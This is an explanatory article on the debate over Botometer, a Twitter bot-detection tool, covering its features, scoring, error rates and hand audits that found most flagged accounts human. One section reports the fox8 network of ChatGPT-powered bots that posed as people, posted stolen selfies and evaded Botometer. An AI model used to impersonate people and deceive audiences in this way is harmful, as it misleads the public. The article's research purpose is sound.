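# Criticism of Indiana University's Botometer: false positives and the validity of bot detection

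## How Botometer scores accounts

Botometer is an online tool that rates how closely a Twitter account resembles known bots, which are accounts run wholly or partly by software. The Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe) at Indiana University built it, and researchers have used its scores to count bots in debates about elections, vaccines and the stock market. Florian Gallwitz and Michael Kreil concluded in 2022 that the whole field of social bot research is "fundamentally flawed". Cresci, Yang and colleagues, two of whom helped develop Botometer, replied in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023) that Gallwitz and Kreil had tested a small, unrepresentative set of accounts and used a different definition of a bot.

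### From tweets to a score

*Botometer 101*, a tutorial for social scientists by Yang, Ferrara and Menczer (2022), gives the fullest plain account of version 4, which OSoMe launched in September 2020. When a user enters an account name, Botometer fetches the account's 200 most recent tweets from Twitter, along with tweets that mention it. It converts this data into more than 1,000 numbers, called features. They fall into six classes: the user profile (such as the length of the screen name, the age of the account and whether it keeps the default picture), the account's friends, its network of retweets and mentions, the timing of its posts, their content and language (such as counts of nouns, verbs and adjectives), and their sentiment.

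In *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots*, Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019) describe several features they added to version 3 to catch particular tricks. One is meant to detect mass deletion. If an account seems to have tweeted once a day for five years but posted 500 tweets a day over the last two days, it has probably been deleting tweets. Another compares time zones, since a profile set to US Eastern time is suspicious if most of its followers are on Moscow time.

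A random forest classifier then converts the features into a score. The forest is a large collection of decision trees, each of which is a chain of simple tests on some of the features. The training algorithm fits these tests to accounts already labeled "bot" or "human". Each tree then classifies the new account, and the bot score is the share of trees that classify it as a bot, from 0 to 1.

Version 4 has several forests. Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*, found that different types of bots have different identifying features. They therefore trained a separate classifier for each type and combined the results with a "maximum rule", which uses the decision made with the highest confidence. According to CNetS's *Botometer V4* (2020), the launch announcement from the developers' research centre at Indiana,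 the types are fake followers, spammers, financial bots, self-declared bots, "astroturf" (political bots, and accounts that trade follows in bulk and delete their posts) and a miscellaneous remainder. Another forest specializes in humans. The redesign changed both the values and the distribution of the scores. Most raw scores in version 3 fell near the middle of the scale, whereas version 4's tend to form two clusters, so a cut-off that suited one version may not suit the other.

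Botometer's scores depend on how the accounts in its training data were labeled. The 14 datasets that Yang and colleagues list for version 4 contain about 37,600 bots and 26,400 humans. People labeled the accounts in seven of the datasets by hand. Other bots came from vendors of fake followers, a public directory of self-declared bots, and groups of accounts that showed signs of coordination. Some of the human accounts belong to celebrities. Nearly half of the bots come from a single collection of pornographic spam accounts. One small dataset, of politicians and bots, comes from Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser, who had published a critique of the tool's false positives, so version 4 was trained on some of the evidence against its predecessor. Yang and colleagues concede that there is no agreed operational definition of a social bot, and that even experienced researchers cannot classify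 some accounts. They use the labels as a proxy for the truth, though critics dispute some of them.

Two of the six feature classes, language and sentiment, assume English. Counting English parts of speech in German tweets produces noise that can shift the score, so Botometer also returns a language-independent score from a model that leaves those features out. The website selects a score based on the language of most tweets in a sample from the account, but researchers who use the programming interface (API) must choose themselves. Since the two scores come from different classifiers, a study should not mix them.

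An account's score also changes over time, because the 200 latest tweets it draws on change as the account posts. Yang and colleagues followed one account that posted about 16 times a week from September 2020 to November 2021, and its score fluctuated throughout. Anyone who rechecks an account long after a study may therefore get a different score, even if the software has stayed the same.

### Versions and present status

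The tool began as BotOrNot in May 2014. Results from different versions are usually not comparable, as its developers themselves warn.

| Version | Period | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| v1 (BotOrNot) | May 2014 to May 2016 | 1,150 features; training data from "honeypots", decoy accounts that attract bots, plus a sample of humans |
| v2 | May 2016 to May 2018 | Adds hand-labelled accounts |
| v3 | May 2018 to September 2020 | 1,209 features; more training data; calibrated scores and the CAP (see below) |
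| v4 | September 2020 to 2023 | Specialized classifiers; scores for each bot type; a redefined CAP |
| BotometerLite | From September 2020 | A faster model that reads only profile data |
| Botometer X | Bulk access from June 2024 | An archive of old scores |
| Botometer Blue | From October 2026 | Scores for accounts on Bluesky |

Botometer lost its supply of fresh tweets when Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data in 2023. Botometer X instead looks up scores that OSoMe calculated from data collected before June 2023, according to the readme of *botometer*, OSoMe's Python package for querying the tool. Those scores come from BotometerLite, a simpler model than version 4. The readme's sample output includes a score and when it was calculated, but no CAP.

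According to *Botometer Pro Api*, an undated entry in Indiana University's data catalogue, the API can also calculate new scores from data that the user supplies. It is unclear which model calculates them. OSoMe's *Archived Projects* lists BotAmp and BotSlayer, two sister tools for measuring how far bots amplify a topic, as unavailable.

In October 2026, OSoMe introduced Botometer Blue, which scores Bluesky accounts from their profiles with a model similar to the one it had used on Twitter (OSoMe, 2026). A new "slop score" estimates how closely an account's recent posts resemble the output of AI-powered bots. OSoMe presents both scores as signals of automation rather than definitive classifications. The published disputes concern the Twitter versions, and researchers probably can no longer exactly rerun a study that used version 3 or 4.

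### Why 0.7 does not mean 70%

A Botometer score is the share of the model's decision trees that vote to classify an account as a bot. An account that scores 0.7 is more bot-like than one that scores 0.3, but Yang and colleagues warn against concluding that it has a 70% chance of being a bot or is 70% automated. Users misread the scores so often that, from version 3 on, the website has shown them on a scale of 0 to 5.

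In version 3, the developers also calibrated the score by fitting a curve that adjusts the raw votes so that, for example, about 70% of training accounts with a calibrated score of 0.7 are bots. This score is still not the probability that a Twitter account is a bot. Yang and colleagues reported in 2019 that their training data were roughly half bots and half humans, and bots are much rarer than that on Twitter. When bots are rarer, it takes stronger evidence to conclude that an account is more likely a bot than a human.

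Their remedy was a second output, the complete automation probability (CAP), which applies Bayes' rule. For a score S,

P(bot | S) = P(S | bot) × P(bot) / (P(S | bot) × P(bot) + P(S | human) × P(human)).

P(S | bot) and P(S | human) are the frequencies of the score among bots and among humans. The developers estimated both by fitting curves to the scores of labelled accounts. They set P(bot), the base rate or share of bots in the population, at 15%, a figure from their own earlier research. On evenly mixed data, a calibrated score of 0.7 is 7/3 times as common among bots as among humans. Applying Bayes' rule with a base rate of 15% lowers the probability that the account is a bot from 70% to 29%. With a base rate of 5%, it would be 11%.

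The accuracy of the complete automation probability (CAP) depends on Botometer's assumption that 15% of accounts are bots. Botometer applied that figure to every account, whatever sample the account came from. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that a sample of suspicious accounts would call for a higher figure. By the same logic, a sample of members of parliament would call for a lower one.

Version 4 changed the CAP from the probability that an account with a given score is a bot to the probability that an account with that score *or higher* is a bot. Because the new figure includes more bot-like accounts, it will normally overstate the probability for an account with exactly that score.

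### Measuring the errors

To count bots, a researcher usually picks a threshold and treats every account that scores above it as a bot. The choice of threshold can determine the result. In a demonstration for the tutorial, Yang and colleagues compared tweets about two cryptocurrencies with tweets about Apple shares. At a threshold of 0.5, likely bots had posted a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets than of the Apple tweets, but at 0.7 the order was reversed.

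Any threshold produces two kinds of error. A false positive is a human whom the tool classifies as a bot, and a false negative is a bot that it classifies as human. Take 1,000 accounts, of which 150 are bots, and a detector that catches 80% of the bots and wrongly flags 10% of the humans. It flags 120 bots and 85 humans, 205 accounts in all, and misses 30 bots. Three measures describe this outcome:

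- *Recall* is the share of all bots that the detector flags: 120 of 150, or 80%.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of all humans that it flags: 85 of 850, or 10%.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged accounts that really are bots: 120 of 205, or 59%.

A false positive rate of 10% sounds modest, yet 41% of the flagged accounts are human, simply because there are so many more humans to get wrong. If the same detector, with the same recall and false positive rate, meets populations with fewer bots, its precision collapses:

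| Bots per 1,000 accounts | Bots flagged | Humans flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 150 | 120 | 85 | 59% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

Yang and colleagues confuse two of these quantities in their tutorial. They give the example of a raw score of 0.96 with a CAP of 90%, so that 10% of the accounts above that score are human, and they call this "a false positive rate of 10%". The 10% is the false discovery rate, which is one minus the precision. If a threshold of 0.96 caught 75 of the 150 bots in the example above, it would also flag about 8 of the 850 humans, a false positive rate of about 1%. A reader who made the opposite mistake, and took an actual false positive rate of 10% to mean that one flagged account in ten is human, would underestimate that share by a factor of four.

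OSoMe's headline figure for accuracy is a different measure, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen bot has a higher score than a randomly chosen human. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For version 4 the developers reported 0.99, after training the classifier on part of the labelled accounts and testing it on the rest. That figure holds only for accounts that resemble the training data. Because the AUC always compares one bot with one human, it doesn't depend on the proportion of bots in the population and is the same in every row of the table above. It also doesn't depend on any particular threshold. A detector with an AUC of 0.99 might, for instance, catch 95% of bots while flagging 5% of humans. Its precision would be 77% if 15% of accounts were bots, and 16% if 1% were.

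### Two meanings of "bot"

These measures can't be calculated without deciding which accounts are bots, and the two sides define bots differently. Cresci and colleagues count any account that is "totally or partially automated". This includes @big_ben_clock, which tweets on the hour and deceives nobody, and a newspaper's account that posts headlines automatically. Gallwitz and Kreil were looking only for malicious social bots, which are automated accounts that pose as people in order to manipulate opinion. Cresci and colleagues say that Gallwitz and Kreil labelled as human both accounts that post news headlines automatically and accounts that cross-post through apps. Under the broad definition, Botometer was right to flag these accounts as bots.

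Cresci and colleagues object that judging a detector by a definition it was not built for inflates its false positive rate. This is a fair point about the detector's accuracy, but OSoMe's own papers have not kept the broad definition of a bot separate from the narrower one. In 2019, Yang and colleagues defined social bots broadly, then said they would focus on accounts that covertly try to manipulate public discourse. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues introduced social bots as accounts that malicious actors create to spread misinformation. Under the broad definition, many apparent false positives are correctly labeled as bots, but the bot count then includes automated clocks and news feeds. A high count on an election hashtag is therefore not, by itself, evidence that anyone tried to manipulate the election.

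## Tests on accounts already known to be human or automated

The simplest way to measure Botometer's errors is to run it on accounts already known to be human or automated and count the mistakes. Choosing these accounts is difficult because people who are easy to verify, such as politicians, may not tweet like ordinary users, and openly automated accounts may not behave like bots that pose as people.

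### Politicians and self-declared bots

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, scored 4,134 accounts with Botometer version 3 every day from 3 March to 2 June 2019. They counted only fully automated accounts as bots. The human accounts belonged to 516 members of the German parliament and 502 members of the US Congress. The bots were 928 "new bots", mostly from Botwiki, a public directory of creative bots, and 27 German-language bots. They also included 2,161 accounts that Botometer's developers had labelled by hand and used to train it. They picked the other accounts to be easy for a person to classify, and so expected the tool to do well.

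"The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research" reports AUCs based on each account's language-independent score, averaged over the three months. The AUC was 0.93 for US politicians and the new bots, 0.86 for the training accounts, 0.77 for German politicians and the new bots, and 0.76 for German politicians and the German bots. For all the accounts together it was 0.85, compared with the 0.94 that Botometer's developers had reported in 2017. The US and German comparisons used the same new bots, so the drop from 0.93 to 0.77 must come from the politicians. Version 3 separated German members of parliament from bots less well than it did members of Congress, even with a score that leaves out the language features.

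To see what results a researcher would get in practice, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser resampled their data so that 15% of the accounts were bots and applied a threshold of 0.76 from a published study of German parties' followers. Precision was 59% and recall was 20%. For German politicians and the new bots, precision was 24% and recall was 10%.

These figures imply an overall false positive rate of about 2.5%. Out of 10,000 accounts, Botometer would flag roughly 300 of the 1,500 bots and 210 of the 8,500 humans. The high threshold avoids flagging most humans, but it misses so many bots that humans still make up two fifths of the flagged accounts. A lower threshold would catch more bots but also flag more people. A CAP cut-off of 0.25, used in another published study, gave a precision of 55% and a recall of 29%.

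OSoMe's developers replied in *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*, the paper that introduced version 4. They accepted that version 3 made many errors of both kinds, but argued that it was unrealistic to treat every politician's account as free of automation, since media teams often run these accounts with scheduling tools. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then examined the 27 politicians who had scored above 0.76. They found one whose account might count as automated, because it reposted everything from the politician's Facebook page. Most of the others had hardly tweeted, which makes scheduling tools an unlikely explanation. The developers also objected that the test left out accounts Twitter had suspended, which could make both precision and recall look worse than they were.

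Rauchfleisch and Kaiser think Botometer can be useful to researchers who validate it by hand on their own data, repeat the scoring over time and share the IDs of the accounts they count as bots. They do not consider it a bad tool in general, but they judge the uncertainty too high for large-scale work. They acknowledge that version 4 performs better overall, but think their criticisms about languages other than English, unstable scores and the unclear meaning of "bot" still apply.

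Yang and colleagues at OSoMe similarly recommend labelling a batch of accounts from the study's own data, first to check whether Botometer is useful there and then to choose a threshold. Where that is not feasible, they suggest repeating the analysis at several thresholds. This is a much weaker check, because it shows whether a result depends on the threshold but not whether the flagged accounts are bots.

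### Scores that cross the threshold

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also used the daily scores to count the accounts whose scores crossed a threshold at least once during the three months.

| Accounts | Crossed a bot score of 0.76 | Crossed a CAP of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| New bots | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| German bots | 22.2% | 33.3% |
| Bots in the training set | 13.9% | 17.7% |
| German politicians | 7.4% | 10.7% |
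| Humans in the training set | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| US politicians | 0.6% | 1% |

OSoMe does not dispute that an account's score can change over time. Yang and colleagues advise users to treat each score as a snapshot of the account at that moment, and to score accounts right after collecting their tweets. This keeps the score relevant to the tweets under study, but it doesn't remove the error. A Botwiki bot was presumably a bot on every day of the test, so a study that scored it on a day when its score was low would have counted it as human.

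Yang and colleagues also recommend comparing the whole distribution of scores between groups, which avoids relying on any single account's score. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had advised against this. In their data, sets of accounts with the same proportion of bots had differently shaped score distributions, and so did sets made up entirely of humans. Two groups of users could therefore have different scores even if they had the same share of bots.

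### Lists of known people and known bots

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) report a cruder test in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*. They ran Botometer on lists of people and institutions. In April 2018, version 2 gave 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter a score above 0.5. In May 2019, version 3 gave 0.4% of members a score that high.

Gallwitz and Kreil suggest that OSoMe may have added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans. This is a guess, and version 3 also brought new training data and recalibrated scores, either of which could have lowered the figure even if OSoMe had not added members of Congress. If the guess is right, it also undermines the best result in Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test, an AUC of 0.93, which came from members of Congress in the same months.

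Botometer did worse on other groups in May 2019. It misclassified as bots 10.5% of NASA-related accounts, 12% of Nobel laureates, 14% of female directors, 17.7% of Reuters journalists, 21.9% of UN Women staff and 35.9% of staff at the German news agency dpa. It also missed 36% of the bots on a list from *New Scientist* and 60.7% of those collected by Botwiki. Such errors continued in version 4. In January 2021 it gave the US president's official account, @POTUS, 3.2 out of 5, and in May 2022 it gave 3.8 to both that account and Joe Biden's own.

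Cresci and colleagues object that social media teams typically manage public figures' accounts, so these accounts do not represent Twitter's users, and testing on them could make the detector look better or worse than it is. Yang and colleagues are harsher, calling it cherry-picking to choose small sets of accounts with high error rates and use them to dismiss all bot detection.

Gallwitz and Kreil concede that hand-picked lists cannot show how reliable Botometer is in a real study, since ordinary users behave in far more varied ways and malicious bots probably do not act like the bots on Botwiki. Still, the share of real people whom the same version of Botometer flagged in the same month ranged from 0.4% to 35.9%, depending on who they were. A researcher therefore cannot assume that one group's false positive rate holds for another.

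### Bots of unfamiliar kinds

Botometer learns from labelled examples, so it may miss bots that differ from them. Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018), in *LOBO*, tested for this problem by scoring up to 1,000 accounts from each of 20 bot collections and counting the share that scored above 0.5. They do not state which version of Botometer they used, but Ferrara (2022), in *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization*, identifies it as version 2.

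The share of bots that Botometer detected varied widely between collections. It flagged 97% of a set of fake followers, between 92% and 99% of three sets of "social spambots" (spam accounts built to imitate real users), and 83% of the bots that had attacked the journalist Brian Krebs. But it flagged only 28% of a set caught with decoy accounts, 7.67% of the accounts in a collection called DeBot, and 2.75% of the "Bursty Bots", which had posted a few links to blacklisted sites right after they were created and then stopped posting.

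Echeverría and colleagues concluded that Botometer "does not perform well enough". Ferrara, who contributed to early versions of the tool, reads the same table as showing accuracy above 90% on most of the datasets. Accuracy is above 90% on 10 of the 20. One of those ten contains a single account, and three small sets of fake followers together contain exactly as many accounts as the larger set, so they are probably the same accounts. The low figures include the one for accounts flagged by DeBot, another bot detector, so some of the "misses" may be humans whom DeBot had misclassified. Echeverría and colleagues ran Botometer only on bot datasets, so their results do not measure false positives.

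Echeverría and colleagues found the same difficulty with their own classifier, which was over 97% accurate on the kinds of bots it had trained on. When they left one kind out of the training data and then tested the classifier on it, it detected less than 1% of the bots of some kinds.

OSoMe designed version 4's specialized classifiers to address this weakness. In a cross-domain test, which uses collections of accounts not used in training, average recall across six test sets rose from 42% with version 3 to 84% with the new design, and precision rose from 52% to 64%. Two of the six sets, both from Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, shared bots with the training data, but the new design still outperformed version 3 after the developers removed the overlap.

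The same paper shows that a high AUC on accounts like those in the training data is a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar accounts. On familiar accounts, the old design had an AUC of 0.97 and the new one 0.96, but the new one detected twice as many of the unfamiliar bots. The developers obtained the public version's AUC of 0.99 after adding the test sets to the training data.

The developers did not report a false positive rate, but it can be estimated from their figures for a combined test set of 9,432 bots and 8,862 humans. Version 4 had a recall of 86%, so it flagged about 8,110 of the bots. Its precision was 70%, so it must have flagged about 11,590 accounts in all, including about 3,480 humans, or 39% of the humans in the set. Version 3 had the same precision but a recall of 77%, which implies a false positive rate of about 35%, so version 4 caught more bots but also flagged more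 people. If only 15% of the accounts had been bots, version 4's precision would have been about 28%.

This inference rests on uncertain inputs. The developers state a threshold of 0.5 for an earlier experiment in the paper but give none for this one, and a higher threshold would flag fewer humans. About three quarters of the bots and 70% of the humans come from a collection of accounts that tweeted about stocks, which were labeled based on signs of coordination. An automated account that acted alone might therefore have been labeled human, and Botometer would be right to flag it. The developers also trained the public version 4 on these accounts afterwards, so the 39% is not its error rate.

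A later independent test had less encouraging results for unfamiliar accounts. Ferrara reports that Alipur and colleagues tested Botometer in 2022, when version 4 was current. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 30% of the bots and 22% of the humans in TwiBot-20, a collection that is not on OSoMe's list of training data for version 4. If 15% of accounts were bots, those rates would mean that only 19% of flagged accounts were bots, compared with 15% of accounts picked at random. Botometer caught 99% of the Botwiki bots, but it also flagged about a quarter of the humans in Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's data. Both datasets were in version 4's training data.

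### The dispute over training data

Critics attribute these failures to Botometer's training data. Gallwitz and Kreil object especially to its use of promotional and spam accounts collected in 2009 and 2010. The researchers who collected these accounts called them "content polluters" and did not claim that they were automated, but OSoMe included more than 15,000 of them in the training data as bots. A classifier trained on such labels may learn to flag human spammers as bots.

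The objection applies to version 3 but not to version 4, because OSoMe dropped the collection, though it gave a different reason for doing so. The developers had noticed 332 accounts labeled "human" that the new design scored as bots and the old one did not. Three quarters of these accounts came from this collection. The developers inspected 50 and judged most of the labels out of date, because the accounts had been inactive for years, had turned to spam or had come under the control of outside apps. But inactivity does not turn a person's account into a bot, so some of these may have been false positives of the new design.

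In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) criticise bot-detection datasets more broadly. They fitted small decision trees, at most four levels deep, to 11 widely used datasets, several of which OSoMe had used to train Botometer. On most of the datasets, these trees were nearly as accurate as the best published detectors. On one popular dataset, they could separate bots from humans with 98% accuracy just by checking whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake". The human accounts in that dataset came from an earlier project on natural disasters. On TwiBot-20, whose creators had automatically labelled verified accounts as human, checking whether Twitter had verified the account was enough.

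Such rules work only on the dataset they come from. Hays and colleagues trained larger models on all but one of the datasets and tested them on the one left out. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots and the share of humans classified correctly, was between 0.52 and 0.57 for six of ten datasets, where guessing gives 0.5. It was above 0.75 for only three datasets, which shared accounts or collection methods with the training data.

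They also tested the idea behind version 4's specialized classifiers and found that simple decision trees could usually tell which dataset a spam bot had come from. A classifier trained on several collections of spam bots may therefore learn the peculiarities of each collection rather than what spam bots have in common.

Cresci and colleagues call the comparison unfair because it sets tiny models fitted to one dataset against detectors built for general use. They add that verification status was part of how the data had been labelled, so a rule based on it is bound to succeed. They also argue that biased datasets are unavoidable, because one operator usually creates all the bots in a botnet, which gives them shared odd traits, and because nobody can draw a random sample of bots designed to avoid detection. They say Hays and colleagues condemned the whole field after testing only one family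 of methods, and presented a weakness that specialists had documented for years as if it were new. Cresci has a stake in the dispute because he led the creation of several of the datasets, including the one with the earthquake tweets.

The complaint about unfair comparison mostly does not apply to Hays and colleagues, who state that they use their small trees only to expose how the data were collected and do not propose them as bot detectors. If no complete dataset is possible, the people who built the existing ones cannot be blamed for the gaps, but this also supports the critics' practical conclusion. If the labelled bots are not a fair sample of all bots, high accuracy on them cannot establish high accuracy on Twitter. However, Hays and colleagues never ran Botometer, and their main tests across datasets used at most four features, such as the numbers of followers and tweets, so their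 near-random results are not an estimate of Botometer's own accuracy.

### Bots that use language models

OSoMe itself documented the clearest case of an unfamiliar kind of bot. For *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. Some bots had posted these refusals by accident. The search found 9,112 accounts, but in a sample of 100, about three quarters seemed to be people sharing ChatGPT's output. Several of the others linked to the same three suspicious websites. Yang and Menczer collected the 1,140 accounts that linked to these sites and named the network "fox8" after one of them.

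At a threshold of 2.5 out of 5, Botometer detected almost none of these accounts, whether by its overall score or by its score for any bot type. OSoMe had trained the tool before ChatGPT's release, and the accounts looked human by the measures it used. They mixed original tweets, replies and retweets, posted stolen selfies and talked to one another. Yang and Menczer write that even experts could not easily identify them one at a time.

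Software that looks for machine-written text was not a reliable alternative. Yang and Menczer averaged the scores that OpenAI's text classifier gave to each account's tweets, and chose the threshold that best separated the fox8 bots from an equal number of humans. That threshold flagged 815 of 1,986 random accounts. They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted one or two very short tweets, such as "thank you" or "amen".

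## Hand checks of accounts that studies had counted as bots

Tests on politicians or self-declared bots show how Botometer treats those groups, but a study of an election or a vaccine debate scores whatever accounts posted about it. To find out how many of the accounts flagged in such a study are actually bots, someone has to check a sample of them by hand. The share that turn out to be bots is an estimate of Botometer's precision in that study. The check can't measure recall, because it leaves out the accounts that Botometer didn't flag.

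The check also requires the list of flagged accounts, which studies rarely publish. Gallwitz and Kreil asked several research teams for their lists and obtained only one. They had the impression that most of these researchers knew their "bots" were largely people, but the only evidence they offer is the researchers' reluctance to share. For their other audit, they had to repeat the study themselves.

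### Followers of German parties

In *Social Bots in Election Campaigns*, Keller and Klinger (2019) used Botometer on the Twitter followers of seven German parties around the 2017 federal election. They counted 7.1% of 638,674 followers as bots before the campaign and 9.9% of 838,026 (about 83,000 accounts) during it. These supposed bots hardly took part in the campaign, and the most popular and most active of them used few political hashtags, almost none of which concerned German politics. Gallwitz and Kreil report in *The Social Bot Fairy Tale*, a newspaper article from June 2019, that Keller named four accounts when asked for examples. All four belonged to German businesses, and Gallwitz and Kreil saw no sign of automation in any of them.

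In May 2019 Gallwitz and Kreil downloaded the followers of the same parties and scored the 521,991 that had tweeted at least once, since Botometer cannot score an account without tweets. At Keller and Klinger's threshold of 0.76, Botometer flagged 270,572 of them, or 51.8%, which taken literally would mean that the share of bots had grown fivefold in 20 months. At the more usual threshold of 0.5, it flagged 67%.

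A change in the software probably explains part of that jump. Keller and Klinger collected their data when version 2 was current, while the repeat used version 3, which calibrated its scores, so a score of 0.76 may not mean the same thing in both versions. The audit therefore tests Keller and Klinger's method with a later version of Botometer and does not check the 83,000 accounts they counted.

Gallwitz and Kreil sorted the flagged accounts by score, and by name where scores were equal, then took the first account and every 2,500th one after it. This gave them 109 accounts with scores from 3.857 to 4.931 out of 5 and prevented them from picking convenient cases. They read each account's tweets, retweets and exchanges with other users, looked for odd timing patterns and checked which apps had sent the tweets. They judged that none of the 109 was a bot "in any meaningful sense of the word",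 and published the full list with a comment on each account.

### Why Botometer flagged them

Gallwitz and Kreil could only guess at most of the causes of the false positives, but they reproduced one. More than 20% of the accounts had only ever posted one tweet, and every new account they tried scored close to the maximum after its first tweet. The sample included a woman who had tweeted only once, in 2017, to ask Microsoft for help with her account.

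Other accounts counted as bots had been inactive for months or years. Münch, Puschmann and colleagues (2019) also found in spot tests for *Bots among us*, a study of German-speaking Twitter, that inactivity leads to high scores. They had provisionally counted 11% of accounts as bots and expected that figure to drop once they accounted for inactivity.

OSoMe acknowledges the problem. Yang and colleagues write that Botometer sometimes performs poorly on inactive accounts because it has too little data on them, and by May 2022 the website showed a warning when a user looked one up. But a researcher scoring half a million accounts uses the API and would not see the website's warning. The weakness is especially serious in studies of party followers, because people can follow a party for years without posting.

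Inactivity might also explain the rise Keller and Klinger reported. The parties gained about 199,000 followers between the two measurements, and the number of flagged accounts grew by about 38,000. People who joined Twitter to follow the campaign would have had few tweets, and version 2 may have wrongly given such accounts high scores, as version 3 did.

Cross-posting and games may explain some of the remaining errors. A local branch of the conservative CDU often sent its Facebook and Instagram posts to Twitter with those platforms' "Tweet" button. Six other accounts had sent at least one tweet through a game app such as *8 Ball Pool*, and such games often reward players for tweeting their progress.

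Darius Kazemi, an independent researcher, traced Botometer's trouble with games to a likely source in its training data. In a series of tweets, Kazemi (2020) described checking the accounts that human labellers had tagged as bots. About 30% of the way through the set, Kazemi had found that about 5% of the accounts checked belonged to players of one mobile game, *One Piece Treasure Cruise*, which posted to their accounts automatically. A Botometer researcher told Kazemi that OSoMe had trained the tool to detect any automation, including a Facebook account that forwards its owner's posts to Twitter. Kazemi called this "narrowly technically correct", but far from what readers imagine when they see "bot" in a headline.

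### Tweets about vaccines

Dunn, Surian and colleagues were the only team that shared its list. In *Limited Role of Bots in Spreading Vaccine-Critical Information Among Active Twitter Users* (2020), they sampled 53,188 US users and examined whom those users followed and retweeted across 21 million vaccine-related tweets from January 2017 to December 2019. They used Botometer, version 2 or 3 judging by the dates, to score the roughly 5.1 million accounts that had posted those tweets, and counted the 197,971 that scored above 0.5 as bots.

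This population was easier for Botometer because every account had tweeted about vaccines during the study, which excluded dormant accounts and nearly all accounts with a single tweet. That helps to explain why Botometer flagged just under 4% of these accounts at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 67% of the party followers.

Gallwitz and Kreil sorted the flagged accounts by user ID and took every 1,500th, which gave them 132. Eleven of these no longer existed. They inspected the other 121 as before, and also tried to identify who was behind each one using web searches, LinkedIn and comparisons of photographs. They judged 116 to be people or organisations with no sign of automation. These included a former director at the World Health Organization, a pediatrician in California, a senior economist at the RAND Corporation and the World Association for Medical Law. At least two people were in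 the data only because they had retweeted an appeal that mentioned vaccinations while seeking a blood donor for a sick golden retriever.

The remaining five accounts used some automation. One belonged to a hospital doctor who used a service that promised more followers, and who had gained 11 in a year. The others were a Dutch feed of science jobs, a feed of articles about pitbulls, an account that shared travel news, and one that retweeted anything tagged #GreenEnergy. None of them had tried to spread criticism of vaccines.

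Botometer's precision was about 4% (five bots in 121 accounts), even when harmless automated accounts are counted as correct detections. Given the sample size, the true precision for accounts that still existed was probably between 1% and 9%.

Dunn and colleagues had concluded that only a small proportion of the vaccine-critical information that reached active US users came from bots. If nearly all the accounts they counted as bots were people, the proportion was even smaller, unless Botometer also missed a great many real bots. The misclassification affects the study's comparisons between bots and humans more, since they mostly compare one group of people with another.

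### Checks by other researchers

Gallwitz and Kreil cite two teams who checked Botometer by hand before relying on it. One team, He and colleagues, inspected a random sample of 500 users from a debate about masks for *Why do people oppose mask wearing?* (2021) and found no bots. Botometer had flagged 29 of the users, a false positive rate of 5.8%. A random sample is a better test than an audit of flagged accounts because it can also reveal bots that Botometer missed. Many of the flagged accounts belonged to people who tweeted a great deal, so inactivity can't be the only cause of false positives.

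Poddar and colleagues (2021) wanted to remove bots from *Winds of Change*, their study of opinions about vaccines. Of their 675 accounts, 68 scored 0.5 or higher on Botometer, but only one of the 68 was automated, and it shared articles from a personal blog. Gallwitz and Kreil presume that the score was the complete automation probability (CAP), in which case at least half of the 68 accounts should have been bots.

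A 2019 check had a very different result. *Bots in the German Twittersphere* (Bruns, 2019) describes later results from the project by Münch and colleagues. The team examined by hand the 50 best-connected accounts that had scored 0.75 or higher. They judged 65% to be bots, including accounts that posted pictures, quotations or news, accounts that automatically followed others back, and some that promoted pirated software.

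The threshold, language and year are almost the same as in the party audit, where Gallwitz and Kreil found no bots. The results probably differ because of the choice of accounts and the definition of a bot. Well-connected accounts are less likely than party followers to have tweeted once and left, and the German team counted harmless automated accounts as bots. Botometer's precision at about the same threshold can evidently range from close to zero to about two thirds, depending on which accounts a study scores.

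Kazemi's informal review of accounts from a COVID-19 study by Ferrara came closer to Gallwitz and Kreil's result. Kazemi praised the study for sharing its data, then used the data to look at accounts with high scores. Every account Kazemi looked at with a score above 0.9 seemed to belong to a real person, typically an older one who shared posts from Facebook. Kazemi did not say how many accounts this covered.

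### How much the samples can establish

Finding no bots among 109 accounts does not rule out bots among the other 270,000. If a share *p* of the flagged accounts were bots, a random sample of 109 would contain none with probability (1 − *p*)^109. That probability is 33% if *p* is 1% (about 2,700 bots) and 5% if *p* is 2.7%. If the sample is treated as random, up to about 7,300 of the flagged accounts could therefore have been bots.

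Gallwitz and Kreil go further and say that the best guess for the number of social bots following the parties is zero. They assume that Botometer does no worse than a random number generator, so bots are no more common among the followers it did not flag than among those it did. Even then, the same 2.7% upper limit would allow for about 14,000 bots among all 521,991 followers.

Even if all 11 deleted accounts in the vaccine sample had been bots, 116 of 132, or 88%, would still have been human, though sampling error could lower that to about 81%. A similar calculation isn't possible for the party audit, because any bot that Twitter suspended between the 2017 campaign and May 2019 had already disappeared from the follower lists. The audit therefore can't show how many bots followed the parties during the election.

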